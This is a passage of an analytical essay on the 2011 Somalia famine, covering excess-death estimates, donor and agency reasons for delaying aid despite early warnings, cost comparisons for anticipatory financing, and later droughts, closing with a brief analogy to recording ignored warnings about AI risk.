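FSNAU and FEWS NET commissioned researchers from two universities to estimate the deaths. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia, 2010-2012*, calculated how many more people died than would have died without the emergency:

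excess deaths = (death rate in the emergency − expected death rate without it) × population

Somalia had no working system for registering deaths, so the researchers relied on 205 household surveys conducted since 2007. For places and months without a survey, they used a statistical model that predicted death rates from conditions such as the buying power of wages, armed conflict, epidemics and the availability of aid.

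The researchers' best estimate was 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, with a range of 244,000 to 273,000. About 133,000 of the dead were children under five, roughly one in ten of the children that age in the area. The range understates the uncertainty because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the emergency. Two other ways of estimating that number, which the researchers trusted less, gave totals as low as 143,000 excess deaths.

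Even a prompt response would have missed some people, so the delay did not cause all of these deaths. But excess deaths exceeded 20,000 a month from May to October 2011, which means at least 53,000 between the start of May and the declaration. FSNAU's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity and famine* puts the peak higher, at about 30,000 a month between May and August. Refugees International's *We Were Warned* says half of the deaths came before the declaration. Excess deaths stayed above 20,000 a month for about three months after the declaration, despite the new money.

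### Why officials waited

Bailey interviewed 30 people from donor governments, aid agencies and warning services. They described officials who felt accountable for wasting public money and much less accountable for failing to prevent a famine. If an official pays for early aid and the crisis never comes, colleagues can easily trace the decision to that official. An aid worker told Bailey that agencies were asking officials "to put their jobs on the line". Many governments share the blame for a famine, because no single donor could have prevented it. Success is also hard to prove, since critics can say that the danger was exaggerated.

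Television coverage changes this calculation because politicians can then be seen to help. One interviewee remembered a minister's office asking for "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon". But news organisations want pictures of suffering, and there are none while the suffering can still be prevented. *Managing Famine Risk* (Bailey, 2013) concluded that delay is often a "politically rational strategy" for donors and the governments of affected countries.

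Aid agencies also had reasons to wait. They did not increase their joint appeal for Somalia as the warnings got worse. One interviewee said a new appeal would have "looked ridiculous" when donors had funded only 35 percent of the existing one. Reopening the appeal would also have meant renegotiating plans the agencies had just finished, so they kept the old one and hoped for rain. In one agency, local staff held back because they wrongly believed an emergency response would put them over budget.

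Oxfam and Save the Children reached a similar conclusion about their own sector. In a joint review, summarised in Oxfam's *Lessons learned can help prevent future disasters and save lives*, they blamed a culture of risk aversion for a six-month delay in aid across East Africa. Many donors wanted proof of a catastrophe before paying to prevent one, and agencies did not want to spend money until they were certain. Both charities raise money for the kind of early aid they recommended, but their self-criticism makes the review more believable.

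Some officials had also grown used to bad news from Somalia. Malnutrition in many areas exceeded emergency levels every year, and one aid worker said the map was "painted red every year". Most of those warnings were true, unlike most sepsis alerts, but they had a similar effect. A donor who had seen an emergency on the map in 2008, 2009 and 2010 could easily mistake 2011 for another dry year.

### War, sanctions and access

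Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, controlled the areas where the famine began, so money was only part of the problem. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's main food agency, had withdrawn from southern and central Somalia in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and a UN finding that armed groups were taking food aid. Al-Shabaab then banned WFP from returning. Agencies did not plan adequately for WFP's absence, even though WFP remained responsible for providing food if nobody else could.

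American law discouraged the agencies that remained, because aid workers could face up to 15 years in prison if their supplies ended up with al-Shabaab. Funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States withdrew support. Donors had reason to worry about diversion, but they gave preventing it priority over preventing famine.

Seal and Bailey (2013) argue in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* that an agency can respond to a warning only if it is present in the area, can reach the people in need, and has enough money, capacity and legal protection. All of these were in short supply. Still, the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and several Islamic charities kept working in areas under al-Shabaab, with some restrictions, so aid could reach at least some people. The United States also partly relaxed its rules on aid after famine was declared,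 but it could have done so in March, when the warning services first named famine as a possibility.

The same drought struck Kenya and Ethiopia. Donors and agencies had accurate warnings there too, and al-Shabaab did not control the affected areas, but aid was still late. Restricted access therefore cannot explain the whole delay in Somalia. But the UN declared famine only in Somalia, which supports Seal and Bailey's view that war was the main reason a food crisis became a famine. Earlier funding would probably have saved many lives in Somalia, though fewer than it could have saved in a country at peace.

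### Whether better warnings would have helped

Somalia is strong evidence against the belief that better information leads to earlier aid. Governments had spent decades improving famine forecasts because of that belief. The two services agreed with each other, warned repeatedly and used a formal definition of famine. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* concludes that preventable emergencies will probably continue, however good the warnings are, unless people have incentives to act early. FEWS NET has an interest in saying that its warnings were good, but the outside reviews also found that they were. Bailey notes that researchers had documented the same gap between warning and action in five African countries in 1995.

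A donor told Bailey that a February forecast, which warned of a severe crisis if the rains failed, was "not useful to unlock resources". Donors responded more to figures for deaths and malnutrition than to figures for rainfall or the number of people at risk. Bailey therefore wanted warning services to forecast how many people would die without early aid. Donors could also compare the actual death toll with that forecast, so an official who funded aid early could claim some credit.

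Greater forecast accuracy would probably have helped less than a planned response. *Five levels of famine prevention* (Howe, Fitzpatrick and Maxwell, 2024) cites a review of FEWS NET forecasts in 25 countries. The forecasts were correct 84 percent of the time for Phase 3 or worse, but only 29 percent for famine. Some of the famine forecasts may have been wrong because they prompted aid that prevented the famine.

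Donors can afford to act on forecasts that are often wrong if early aid is cheap enough. A 2012 study for the British government, which Bailey summarises, modelled 20 years in which a drought struck every five years. It compared the cost of an emergency response with the cost of buying supplies early and helping herders sell, feed and treat their animals before they weakened. Early aid for one drought cost $85 million in Wajir, Kenya, compared with $257 million for an emergency response. In southern Ethiopia, the figures were $209 million and $1,614 million. If early aid makes the emergency response unnecessary, it is cheaper on average whenever:

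chance of a crisis > cost of early aid ÷ cost of an emergency response

Wajir: 85 ÷ 257 = 33%

southern Ethiopia: 209 ÷ 1,614 = 13%

These figures come from a model, and early aid may not prevent the whole emergency. If it saved only half the cost of the emergency response, the chance of a crisis would have to be above 66 percent in Wajir and 26 percent in southern Ethiopia for early aid to be worth its cost. Forecasts that were right 84 percent of the time would still be good enough, even before counting the lives saved. Donors were therefore reluctant more because of who would be blamed for a mistake than because of how often the forecasts were wrong.

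### Agreeing on money and actions in advance

If officials have strong reasons to delay, one remedy is for them to decide before the warning arrives. In an anticipatory scheme, donors and agencies choose a measurement, such as rainfall, and the level that will release the money. They also agree on who will receive it and what the recipients will do. When the measurement passes that level, payment follows without another political debate.

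When a drought indicator crosses a set threshold, Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme pays more people and gives them larger amounts. Ethiopia has a similar arrangement in its Productive Safety Net Programme, which provided regular cash or food to about 7.6 million people. In a crisis, the programme could draw on a contingency fund worth up to 20 percent of its budget, and then on a larger reserve. Evaluations found that it helped keep vulnerable households from destitution in 2011, although money from the larger reserve was slow to arrive.

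Insurance is another way to commit the money. A donor pays a regular premium, and the insurer pays out if rainfall drops below an agreed level. WFP tried this in Ethiopia in 2006. The payment is quick because nobody has to prove that people are hungry, but rainfall is an imperfect guide to hunger. The policy could pay out in a dry year when families have enough stored food, and pay nothing when fighting closes the markets.

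Bailey proposed releasing money in stages, to make early decisions easier for cautious donors. At the first warning, donors would release a small sum for joint planning. Agencies would then begin "no regret" work, such as improving water sources, which is useful even if the crisis never comes. If one rainy season failed, they would expand their aid to protect livelihoods, and if the next failed too, they would switch to a full emergency response. Oxfam's example of the possible savings comes from one part of Ethiopia, where preparing water sources for a drought cost $900,000, while trucking water to 80,000 people for five months cost more than $3 million.

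Releasing money earlier could have made a large difference in Somalia. Agencies working with herders in the region found that they needed three to five months to start a response. If money had been released in January 2011, after the first rains failed, aid could have arrived between April and June. With the same delay, aid funded on July 20 would have arrived between late October and late December, after the deadliest months. The agencies also found that they might be able to cut the delay to days or weeks by doing some tasks in advance, most of which needed no new funding.

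Donors have since adopted parts of this approach. According to *Humanitarian management of drought needs better water security data*, the 2011 famine helped prompt calls for proactive financing, and the UN's emergency fund now has money for anticipatory action. But people Howe and colleagues interviewed said such schemes remained short of funds, suited droughts better than wars, and often could not reach the people in greatest need. A payment agreed in advance would have dealt with donors' hesitation in 2011, but al-Shabaab could still have blocked the aid and American law could still have deterred agencies.

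### The droughts after 2011

Donors and agencies responded better to Somalia's next severe drought. In 2017 they adopted a "no regret" policy, increased aid without waiting for a famine declaration, and let field offices make some decisions that headquarters had made in 2011. Refugees International credits these changes with saving many lives, and the UN did not declare a famine in Somalia that year. The comparison is encouraging but far from controlled, because the drought was different and Somalia had replaced its transitional government in 2012, which may have made it easier for donors to help.

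The improvement did not last. During the next major drought, Refugees International wrote that the lessons had "failed to hold", despite more than a year of warnings. WFP eventually assisted more than four million people a month during the 2022–2023 response, according to Xinhua's *WFP warns of critical funding shortfalls as climate risks surge in Somalia* (2026).

By 2026, both the warnings and the response had become less reliable. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that the Trump administration suspended FEWS NET for six months in early 2025, as part of a freeze on foreign aid. The service returned, but in the summer of 2026 it stopped updating its reports on Somalia and left Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan out of a regular forecast. The State Department said on August 31 that reporting on all three would resume in September.

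The United States froze nearly all its humanitarian aid to Somalia in January 2026, after accusing Somali officials of seizing food aid and destroying a WFP warehouse. In July, the UN said one district was at credible risk of famine and about 6 million people faced critical food insecurity, according to allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026). WFP expected that from October it would help fewer than 5 percent of the nearly 1.5 million Somalis facing emergency-level hunger, or fewer than 75,000 people.

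The September edition of IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) projected that nearly 26,000 displaced people around the city of Baidoa would face catastrophic hunger, with a risk of famine if severe floods came. In November, IPC analysts withdrew the famine projection because the worst flooding had not happened. They still expected 5.3 million Somalis to face a food crisis or worse through December.

Lucky weather, rather than a late surge of aid, prevented the worst case. The September warning was still reasonable, since it was about something that might happen. But a donor who refused to pay can now cite the outcome as a reason to refuse again.

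### What an ignored warning is worth as a record

The warnings of 2010 and 2011 failed to prompt early aid, but they were useful afterwards. Without dated bulletins and briefings, governments could have blamed the famine on an unforeseen drought. Instead, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, Philippe Lazzarini, accepted that "we could have done more before famine was declared", according to UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013). Reformers used the warnings to show that a lack of information had not been the main problem and to argue for money agreed in advance. If the record contributed even a little to the earlier response in 2017, it may have saved thousands of lives.

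Identifying who was responsible was much harder. The bulletins establish what agencies and donors could have known and when, but one of Bailey's interviewees said there were often no "paper trails" to show whether anyone had decided to ignore them. Blame therefore fell on the international community as a whole, and not on individuals whose careers might have suffered. Bailey recommended that agencies record every decision about a warning and the reasons for it, including decisions to do nothing. This would take very little effort and would make the record far more useful.

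A government that both pays for famine warnings and decides on aid can also weaken the warnings, and it may have a reason to do so when they show the harm its decisions caused. Jeremy Konyndyk, the president of Refugees International and a former senior US aid official, told NPR that FEWS NET's reports on countries that had lost American aid were "documenting the damage of their own decisions", which he thought the administration did not want seen. The State Department attributed changes in coverage to factors such as need, access, cost and policy priorities.

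The benefit of recording an ignored warning also depends on whether there is a later crisis in which people can apply the lesson. Suppose the record raises the chance of prompt aid in the next drought by 20 percentage points, and prompt aid would save 50,000 lives. The record would then save 10,000 lives on average, but it would not help the people who died in the first famine. Somalia has had several severe droughts since 2011, so there have been chances to apply the lesson. If an AI model caused a catastrophe from which society could not recover, nobody would have that chance, and proof that a company had seen the danger would be almost useless.

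A record could still help before such a catastrophe if decision-makers expected it to be used against them. In Somalia, donors attended briefings for months and still waited. The record did not name them, so they had little to fear from it. An AI company's managers might behave differently if they had to sign any decision to continue after an alarm and outsiders could read it immediately, in time to object.
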